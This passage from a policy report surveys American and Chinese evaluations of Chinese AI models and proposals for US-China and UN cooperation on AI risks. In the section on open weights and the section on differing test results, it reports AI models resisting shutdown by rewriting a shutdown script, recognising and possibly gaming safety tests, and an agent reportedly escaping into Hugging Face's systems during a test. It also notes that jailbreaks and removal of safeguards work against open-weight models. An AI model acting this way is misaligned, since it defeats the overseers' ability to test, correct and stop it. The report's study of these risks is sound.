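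The loss-of-control measure is the least direct. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning because a model that misreports its abilities or actions would be hard to supervise. But a model can be dishonest without being able to escape human control.

For each area, the platform gives a model a Capability Score and a Safety Score. Its Risk Index reflects both, so that a capable model with weak safeguards ranks as riskier than an equally capable one with strong safeguards. A simplified index shows how such a combination behaves, although Concordia AI's own weighting may differ:

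risk = capability × (1 − safety ÷ 100)

A model with a capability of 50 and a safety score of 80 has a risk of 50 × 0.2, or 10. If its successor reaches a capability of 80 with the same safety score, the risk rises to 16. If the safety score also drops to 60, the risk is 32. To keep the risk at 10 as capability rises to 80, the developer would have to raise the safety score to 87.5.

Concordia AI also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the group of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of its members in 2025 were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They were much more capable than other models but about equally safe.

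In the year before the first report, the highest Risk Index that any model had reached rose by 31% in cyber, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Because these figures track only the riskiest model in each area, one careless release can raise them even if most developers improve. Risk varied among developers in both countries. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout, but Grok, another American family, had the sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen rose early and then fell in cyber, biology and chemistry, while Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology.

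Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that, by the first quarter of the year, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. One possible reason is that developers know fairly well how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, whereas honesty and acceptance of human control are harder to define and train.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This is compatible with the better safeguards of the spring, since an index can rise when capabilities grow faster than safeguards improve. But a new version can also use harder tests or a different scale, so the rise is good evidence of growing danger only if Concordia AI scored the older models in the same way as the new ones.

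The framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab sets two kinds of threshold for when developers should act. If a model crosses a "yellow line", an early warning, its developer should strengthen safeguards and control its release more tightly. If it crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend development or deployment. A high Risk Index does not by itself show that a model has crossed a red line, because the index is based on benchmark scores, not on a demonstration that the model can cause the harm in practice.

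### The American government's evaluations

The US government tests Chinese models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has recently been using the name CAISSI. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, CAISI compared the company's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption, and also examined censorship. Severe risks are only part of what these topics cover, and most of them matter to a government that wants to know whether its companies are ahead and whether its citizens should use the rival product.

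In May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that explains its method in more detail. CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks in five subjects: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated overall ability with a technique from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ). The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty.

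CAISI rates models' ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7% of the time.

CAISI concluded from such scores that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results had put it about two months behind. The difference came largely from the choice of benchmarks. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. A developer can report the tests its model does best on, and the model may have been trained on public questions. CAISI chose its benchmarks before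 it saw the results, so its estimate is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's.

The overall figure is less useful for judging severe risks because CAISI gives each subject equal weight, so mathematics counts as much as cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, DeepSeek's model solved an estimated 32% of difficult hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

Later evaluations focused more on dangerous abilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was similar overall to an American model from December 2025, but its cyber abilities matched those of one from February 2026. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The newest Chinese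 model on CAISI's list of evaluations is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

### CAICT's tests and certificates

CAICT's safety tests work more like product certification. According to ChinAI, companies register to take part, CAICT tests their products in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results. Companies that expect to do badly can presumably choose not to register. The 2026 round has five categories: models, the platforms companies build them on, applications such as AI smartphones, AI used for security work, and infrastructure.

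The results are still often unflattering. In the test of 15 coding models described earlier, 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. AI Safety in China reports that the models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced attacks on their safeguards. They resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at three times its usual rate when testers tried to induce it. Outsiders cannot tell how serious that increase was without the model's name or the starting rate.

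CAICT has pointed out that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods to look for different things. Foreign testers concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers check whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values. Chinese testers could therefore rate a model well for refusing to discuss a banned political subject, while CAISI could count the same refusal against it as censorship.

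### *Red Lines* and the case for measuring absolute risk

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, Remler (2026) proposes measuring risk by what Chinese systems can already do, and objects to the habit of measuring how many months China is behind. He argues that a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens Americans even if an American system is better. He adds that policy based on rankings makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

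Remler assesses systems from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.ai). He sorts the dangers into three domains. The "kinetic" domain covers military uses, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The "cognitive" domain covers censorship, surveillance, influence campaigns and espionage. The third covers industrial dominance and economic dependence. Harm can come from the Communist Party using a system directly, or from other countries adopting Chinese systems and becoming dependent on them.

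Some of the report's figures appear in a Chinese translation, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, above a human average of 22.6%. Leading Chinese models solved about 50% to 56% of the tasks in a hard programming test, within five to ten percentage points of two leading American models. Overall, according to the translation, Chinese models lag American ones by three to twelve months. In a preface, the Chinese editors call the report a product of confrontational thinking and tell readers to approach it critically.

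The argument for absolute measurement is sound, and Concordia AI similarly warns that a less capable model is not necessarily less risky to deploy. But if absolute capability were all that mattered, the best American models would be the most dangerous. Remler answers that the most significant risks come from the political system behind Chinese models, including laws that oblige companies to help the intelligence services. Benchmarks can't test that claim, which depends on evidence about how the party uses AI, so a reader can accept all of Remler's scores without accepting it.

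Remler writes that AI agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The number appears to come from CAISI's 2025 evaluation. If so, *Red Lines* is not independent confirmation of CAISI's finding.

Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese model's release. As of June 2026, the department had published three assessments, after delays of weeks or months. CAISI's next assessment, of GLM-5.2, came out 31 days after the model. Faster publication would help companies deciding whether to adopt a model, but in three days testers could do little more than run standard benchmarks, and more revealing work often takes longer.

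### Why open weights help both testers and attackers

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, which makes them unusually easy to examine. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers it controlled and did not need DeepSeek's permission. It first reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Testers with a downloaded copy can also repeat an experiment a year later on exactly the same model. If they use the developer's online service instead, the developer can change the model, add filters or block their account.

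The freedom to download and modify open-weight models also weakens their safeguards. Some safeguards are filters that a company runs around its model, and these are not included in the download. Others are refusals trained into the model, which anyone with the parameters can alter. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but cautioned that users who run such a model themselves can get around even robust safeguards. A safeguard score for an open-weight model therefore describes the model as released, which attackers can modify.

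Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, tested an August version of the same model in five areas, with and without additional guardrails. When attackers adapted their attempts to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In tests of whether the model would accept being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

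Developers have the most control just before they publish the weights. In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave defenders some time, but Z.ai could not make the safeguards permanent.

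### Why testers reach different results

The testers broadly agree that in 2026 the best Chinese models were months behind the best American ones and weaker on the hardest cyber tasks, and that their safeguards failed under determined attack. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's August model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the leading closed and open-weight models in all five areas. It also found that the model could help users exploit flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Organisations in Beijing and Washington with opposite political incentives have reached similar conclusions, which makes those conclusions more credible.

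On narrower questions, the result can depend on the task. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, where a model must turn a flaw into a working attack, while the leading American models scored 76.2%. Finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it, and the American models in the second comparison may also have been stronger. People could cite the first result to argue that China has caught up, or the second to argue that it is far behind.

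For ExploitBench, the British and American institutes switched off the outer safeguards of the closed American models to measure their full ability. The scores therefore compare the models' maximum abilities, and ordinary users of the American models would get less help. The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, so the practical difference for an attacker may be smaller than the scores suggest.

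The language of a test can also affect its result. Most of the benchmarks Concordia AI names come from English-language research, and a model that refuses a request in English may not refuse it in Chinese. A fair comparison would give each model the same requests in both languages, which is one argument for joint testing.

Simulated attacks can overstate or understate a model's abilities. UK AISI acknowledges that its practice networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. CAISI used a standard agent program and a fixed compute budget, and a patient attacker with better tools might get more out of the same model.

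A newer difficulty is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found this in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may treat the situation as fiction and do something dramatic that it otherwise would not. Concordia AI often noticed this awareness in its shutdown test and advised caution, so the 40% figure could be too high or too low.

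DeepSeek commissioned that assessment, which is another reason for caution. Concordia AI states that the two agreed on the fee in advance, whatever the outcome, and that DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. These are good terms, and the published weaknesses suggest that Concordia AI used its freedom. But any company that earns part of its income from such work has some reason to keep its clients.

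None of these tests can rule out behaviour that appears only in situations the testers did not think of. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. That is true of American models too, but American officials can ask American companies how they trained a model. For a Chinese model, they usually have only the weights and whatever the developer chose to publish.

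## The case for narrow cooperation between Washington and Beijing

American officials who want to know how a Chinese company tested its models could ask the Chinese government and offer to answer the same questions about American companies. Researchers in both countries want the two governments to exchange this kind of information, but only about dangers that would hurt both. They assume that the United States and China will stay rivals in AI and that neither will give up an advantage to please the other.

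### What both rivals could lose

Xiao, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), accepts in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that the United States and China may find it hard to become partners in AI. Xiao argues that they still have a duty not to become "joint contributors to systemic, or even existential, risk". R. David Edelman, a former American official, has spent seven years in unofficial talks with CISS, which he describes in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) as a product of mutual interest, without mutual trust. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in China Daily, thinks the two countries can "continue to compete vigorously in AI" while they reduce shared risks.

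The case rests on self-interest. If an accident at a Chinese laboratory could hurt Americans, then Americans benefit when Chinese developers get better at preventing accidents, and the same is true in reverse. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, which would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. Sheehan adds that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will assume that it is racing recklessly, and will then see their own caution as pointless.

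Xiao cites a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. The incident is good evidence that accidents spread from one organisation to another, but weaker evidence for cooperation between governments, since anyone can download Z.ai's model without the Chinese government's permission.

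Talks between Washington and Beijing help only when one side has something the other cannot get by itself, such as early warning of an accident, an explanation of a strange event, or knowledge of how a foreign developer tests its models. A shared danger is not enough to justify talks, because a government can protect its own hospitals without them. The proposals below are best judged by whether they would give a country something it cannot get alone.

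Supporters keep the agenda short because broad talks break down easily. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal by Godek and Elmgren for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks on shared risks if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some use in attending. Supporters also thought the timing was right. Scott Singer, who convenes Track 2 dialogues for the Carnegie Endowment, wrote during the May summit that 2026 was "a much better time than 2024". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), dates the change to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly.

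### What the two governments would do

The most detailed proposal is for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents. Godek and Elmgren want a standing body in which officials would first agree on what counts as an AI incident and how to classify it. They would regularly exchange information about risks and domestic rules, set procedures for reporting an incident to each other, and meet afterwards to review it. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists.

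Suppose an American company lost control of an AI agent, which broke into the computers of a Chinese power company. An American official would tell a named Chinese counterpart which system was involved, that nobody had ordered the intrusion, and how to block it. This would give Beijing more than its own suspicions to go on in the first few hours. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. The notice would be most useful if it contained details that Chinese officials could check against their own records, and if reviews of smaller incidents had shown that American notices were usually accurate.

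Xiao would start smaller, with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies that could later grow into a crisis channel. The AI incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles this idea.

A crisis hotline also works only if the other side answers. In an article for ChinaTalk, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, recalled that during the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a line the two militaries had set up for crises, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Godek and Elmgren base their proposed body on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two militaries discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air. That agreement has a similar weakness, because such a channel can survive a crisis but be unavailable during it. China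 cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

Keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and criminals has the widest support. Xiao calls it the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and suggests that the two governments draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable, and name kinds of infrastructure that deserve protection. Xiao also suggests that they make their systems for marking AI-generated content compatible and respond together to fraud. The negative lists would go further than the protocol that Treasury Secretary Bessent described in May, because they could also apply to the governments' own hackers.

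Open-weight models are the hardest part of this problem. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to press China to restrict them, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies and the Trump administration encourages open models. They propose joint technical work on making open models safer. But anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, so even if the two governments shared every known method, a skilled group could still use a released model without safeguards. Cooperation would have more effect before release, for example if the governments compared views on what developers should test while they still hold the weights, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3.

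Exchanges on evaluation methods are central to Sheehan's plan. Each side would explain how it tests whether a model can, for instance, discover new pathogens or evade its operator's control. Xiao wants a joint technical working group to hold such exchanges regularly as models change. Participants would have to choose their subjects carefully to avoid leaking capabilities. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, consider it fairly safe to share lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. They are more wary of sharing training methods that make a model more obedient, because these also make it more useful. If technical exchanges seem too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing general approaches to testing instead.

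Sheehan thinks American officials could also learn from how Chinese regulators run their system. Sheehan credits China with the world's most detailed AI regulations, including compulsory registration and testing, labels for AI-generated content and rules for companion chatbots, but doesn't want Washington to copy a system that also serves censorship.

Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026, *Ahead of Beijing*) spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April as private researchers to discuss loss of control, which they consider AI's biggest risk. Steven Kelly, of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, presented indications and warning, a method in which intelligence analysts work out which signs would come before a disaster and then watch for them. Karson Elmgren, one of the two people behind the incident proposal, spoke about using AI systems to help supervise other AI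 systems. They judged that there was enough common ground for structured talks, but they had arranged the meetings in order to find it.

The two governments could also extend their November 2024 statement on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, sets out three options in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. The two countries could persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle and bring it to the United Nations. They could apply it to other weapons with a strong deterrent effect, once Track 2 experts had identified them. Or they could make it more detailed by dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and looking for the risks that AI creates at each. The present statement covers only a president's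 decision to use a weapon, and not earlier steps such as the interpretation of radar signals by software.

Sun advises against rushing into substantive military talks. An earlier Brookings proposal, *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* by Graham Webster and Ryan Hass, went a little further by suggesting common expectations about how rigorously each military should test AI before using it. In November, Bessent reported an understanding on military decisions that would also extend the statement if Beijing confirmed it.

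### The same rules, or only the same information

Supporters of narrow cooperation disagree about whether the two countries should promise to do the same things. Sheehan thinks they should not, and calls the alternative "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did, and the most important decisions would be domestic. Talks would help each side get better at safety and understand better what the other was doing. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan also rules out trading chips for safety promises, arguing that a government making a half-hearted concession would not do the work well.

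Sheehan's version does not require the Americans to believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously. After several rounds of detailed questions, it is often clear whether the other side has thought hard about the risk. Sheehan calls the result confidence in the other side's understanding, as opposed to its intentions, and admits that understanding does not guarantee action.

China's specialist institutes seem to take safety more seriously than most of its company laboratories do, so a dialogue with only the specialists would give the Americans too favourable an impression of Chinese attitudes to safety. The Chinese could be misled in the same way if they met American safety researchers but nobody who decides when a company releases a model.

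MacCarthy and Schonander adopt a stricter version of Sheehan's idea, in which technical officials would regularly discuss a few risks but negotiate nothing. They reject the view of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, that the talks should aim for agreements to place some limits on AI development in both countries. They also think Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, expects too much in hoping for red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. They cite the nuclear statement as evidence. In their view, each side had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and the two governments negotiated only when and where to say so.

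Their position is somewhat inconsistent. They write that the parties should not aim even for shared norms, but the nuclear statement they offer as a model is hard to see as anything but a shared norm. They also allow that red lines might come later, after the parties have built confidence.

The Chinese authors call for more joint action. Xiao sees room for "convergence" on evaluation methods, what developers should test before release, and how to report incidents. Sun considers mutually acceptable red lines crucial for AI in nuclear systems.

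| Authors | What the two sides would do | Would they have to act alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | Share emerging threats, testing methods and experience of regulation | No |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Hold regular technical exchanges on a short list of risks | No, though red lines might come later |
| Godek and Elmgren | Define, report and review incidents | Yes, in how they notify each other |
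| Xiao | Set up contact points, a technical working group and negative lists | Partly, and mostly by choice |
| Sun | Extend the nuclear statement and agree red lines | Yes, where they agree red lines |

If the two countries converged, they would have to agree on whose standards to use. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reports and evaluation methods, according to Concordia AI's newsletter issue *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But Cai warns that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defined alone. The parallel approach avoids this dispute because neither side has to adopt the other's standards.

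Which approach is better probably depends on the danger. A country that learns of a better test for loss of control can use it whatever the other country does, so sharing information is enough to make progress. With biological misuse, one careless release of an open-weight model can undo the caution of every other developer. Sharing information would not solve that problem unless both countries also acted on it. Sheehan accepts that the parallel approach might prove insufficient as the technology develops.

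Writers also define "narrow" differently. MacCarthy and Schonander list offensive cyber capabilities, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Xiao also uses the word but includes protecting children, jobs and education, which may be the easiest subjects for showing goodwill. Sun adds climate forecasting and peacekeeping. An easy early success could help the talks continue, but it could also let both governments announce progress every few months without addressing a severe risk.

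They also disagree about the surrounding politics. The American authors would leave export controls in place and keep them out of the talks. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting, which would in practice limit Washington more than Beijing. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to shape much of the discussion.

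The official talks of 2024 went badly, and two accounts blame poor preparation. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates, since Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who worked on China policy in government, calls the meeting "shambolic" in *From Geneva* and blames the diplomats for not agreeing on an agenda beforehand. Both explanations may be correct. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the next delegations to include both senior officials and technical experts. In September 2026, finance and trade officials led both sides.

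### How a Track 2 dialogue works

Researchers have already tried two further ideas, scenario exercises and shared definitions, in unofficial talks. Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. One of the longest-running, between Brookings and CISS on AI and national security, began in October 2019 and held its 14th round in February 2026.

The dialogue grew out of a conference session that CISS hosted in July 2019. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants, Xiao recalled that after the session Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister about starting it. Chris Meserole, who helped launch the dialogue on the American side, feared that two countries building up military AI without any contact could stumble into a conflict. He also thought that norms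 would form more easily between two countries first and then spread, as they had with nuclear weapons.

The organisers look for people who know the technology or their government's thinking. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, has led the American team. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists a Chinese team that includes two retired senior colonels and a director at CICIR, the think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, along with scholars of law and engineering. A few other members preferred not to be named. Xiao described a wider pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts, who meet among themselves between rounds even if they do not travel.

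Two private donors, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the meetings. The teams published nothing for the first few years, which Meserole believes made people more willing to speak openly. They meet in third countries, but met by video when the pandemic stopped travel. Meserole believes they could carry on this way partly because participants already knew each other from dinners and conversations outside the sessions.

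Before the early rounds, each team sent the other written memos. Meserole found that the ones on how AI systems fail were the most useful. Some people who wanted rapid adoption of military AI argued that the other country did not understand these failures and would not bother with safeguards, so caution was pointless. The memos gave participants evidence against that argument.

Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025) shows how the organisers plan a meeting. Nearly 40 people met in Munich for two days in February 2025. Xiao and Tucker Hamilton, a former head of AI testing for the US Air Force, led a session on more than 20 terms, including "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". Michael Sellitto of Anthropic led a session on ranking risks. The third session was an exercise about AI in military command systems. At dinner, a Tsinghua dean took questions about China's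 AI industry.

Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, designed many of the exercises. They began as short hypothetical cases that drew people away from their prepared remarks. In one kind, an AI-enabled weapon does something nobody ordered, and the players have to stop the conflict from growing. Schneider wrote the cases so that either country could be at fault. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team, and the two sides took turns writing the scenarios. Each side's choice of scenario also showed what it feared most. Xiao has suggested that the two governments hold exercises like these, jointly or in parallel.

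According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams had reached several shared understandings by April 2024, including that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed the nuclear principle seven months later, though the timing does not prove that the dialogue influenced them. The word "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. Schneider noted in early 2025 that Washington had published policies on military AI, while the participants were still waiting for comparable documents from China.

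Neither government is obliged to listen to Track 2 dialogues. Edelman argues that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, and that a Track 2 dialogue lets them borrow an idea or deny any connection to it. This arrangement makes frank discussion possible, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge what officials learned. By contrast, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) contains the digital economy dialogue's recommendations and a list of its participants.

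Most public information about the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue comes from people who run it, who naturally think it worthwhile but do admit its limits. Xiao has said that political tension held back progress and that each new set of sanctions made meetings harder. Hass describes rounds that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden advances.

### The glossary

The dialogue's main public product is a glossary of AI terms. The teams started it because they kept finding that they used the same word for different things. By February 2023, CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42. The first six they discussed in detail, a year later, included "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". Brookings published the *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* on 30 August 2024. The teams added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

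The glossary deliberately gives American and Chinese definitions side by side rather than a single wording that both sides could tolerate. For the first six terms, it compares definitions that the two governments had already published. This shows where the countries differ, but an entry does not represent an agreement between them. Dong Ting of CISS, who worked on the glossary, said the discussion of "meaningful human control" was meant to show how each side's technology and security culture shaped its view.

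Progress has been slow. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the teams proposed 20 terms about risk at the Munich meeting and defined nine. Xiao took encouragement from the five official nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of work, but AI changes too quickly for negotiators to spend that long on definitions.

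The work on definitions now covers severe risks. In early 2025, Hass's impression was that Chinese participants were more sceptical than Americans about artificial general intelligence. Lu Chuanying, a member of the Chinese team, doubted that the current technical approach would lead to it, while Xiao described a fierce debate within China. A year later, more than 40 participants spent part of the 14th round on terms related to loss of control and on ways to prevent it, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). People can usefully agree on what losing control of such a system would mean even if they disagree about how soon one will arrive.

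### A poll and a comparison of documents

For the ChinaTalk article, which appeared in September 2026, Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for official talks from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Seven of the respondents were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on Track 2 dialogues or AI safety. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks would lead to meaningful progress, given all the ways such talks fail, and value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

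Both groups thought that cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks, namely nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about almost every topic and considered the topics more urgent. Four had the best combined ratings:

- the risk that current or soon-to-be-released models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
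- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

The first three overlap heavily because all concern people who might use AI to cause mass harm. They support Xiao's view that misuse by non-state actors is the best place to start. Loss of control, which Kelly and colleagues put first, is not among the four.

A poll of 13 people cannot rank the topics reliably. If one of seven respondents changes a rating from 2 to 4, the average rises by almost 0.3 points, which could easily reverse the places of two topics. The difference between the groups is more informative because it appears on nearly every topic, but the same few people rated all the topics, so one or two respondents who tend to be optimistic could have produced much of it. Kimmel also found the respondents through professional contacts and referrals. The officials were all American,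 so their feasibility ratings are partly guesses about what Beijing would accept.

The officials may have been more pessimistic because they had watched earlier talks collapse, or because they knew less about what technical experts can usefully exchange. The poll cannot distinguish between these explanations. Kimmel concludes that AI safety specialists need to explain themselves better to policymakers who are tired of fruitless talks with China, and that officials should consult those specialists.

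Some of the 12 topics came from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a larger study in which Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 important policy and company documents from the two countries to find common ground. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals. This method covers far more of what the two countries have written than a poll of 13 people could, and others can repeat it.

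Washington and Beijing may still use similar wording for different aims. Kimmel points out that when Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, he could have meant protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. It is also easy to read too much agreement into shared wording, as the study itself does with the nuclear statement. It says the two countries agreed to limit the use of AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, but the presidents affirmed only that humans should control the decision to use those weapons.

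## The case for global rules made through the United Nations and third countries

Even if Washington and Beijing had a working channel for AI incidents, a hospital in Nairobi that ran the same software as American and Chinese hospitals would hear about a dangerous flaw only if one of the two governments passed the warning on. Most countries are in that position, with no frontier developer and no seat in the talks, but they face the same dangers. A developer who disliked American and Chinese rules could also rent computers in a third country, and the two governments cannot prevent that by themselves.

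UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Chinese government agrees. In Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI did not belong exclusively to major countries. But people who accept this argument want different things. Some want binding rules under the UN, some want help building their own AI industries, and others would settle for scientists everywhere working from the same evidence.

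### What the Chinese government proposes

China's fullest statement is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the organisers of WAIC released in July 2025. The text, in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by calling AI "an international public good that benefits mankind" and contains 13 proposals on innovation, infrastructure, sustainability and safety.

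Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* highlights the plan's safety measures. Countries would test models on shared platforms and recognise each other's results. They would exchange information about threats, trace misuse, write safety guidelines for open-source developers and spend more on research into how models work. The plan leaves technical standards to existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. It also asks for an early start to a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI, both of which now exist.

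On paper, this plan goes further than most of the narrow proposals for Washington and Beijing. Under mutual recognition, one country would accept another's test, whereas Sheehan's parallel approach would only require each side to explain how it tests. But the plan still has no named ministry backing it.

A year later, Xi (2026) told WAIC in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He put open source and economic growth first and risk second. On risk, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and near the end he called for better measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, identified this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines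 World AI Conference*, she also doubted that Chinese leaders worry about the same failures as the international AI safety community.

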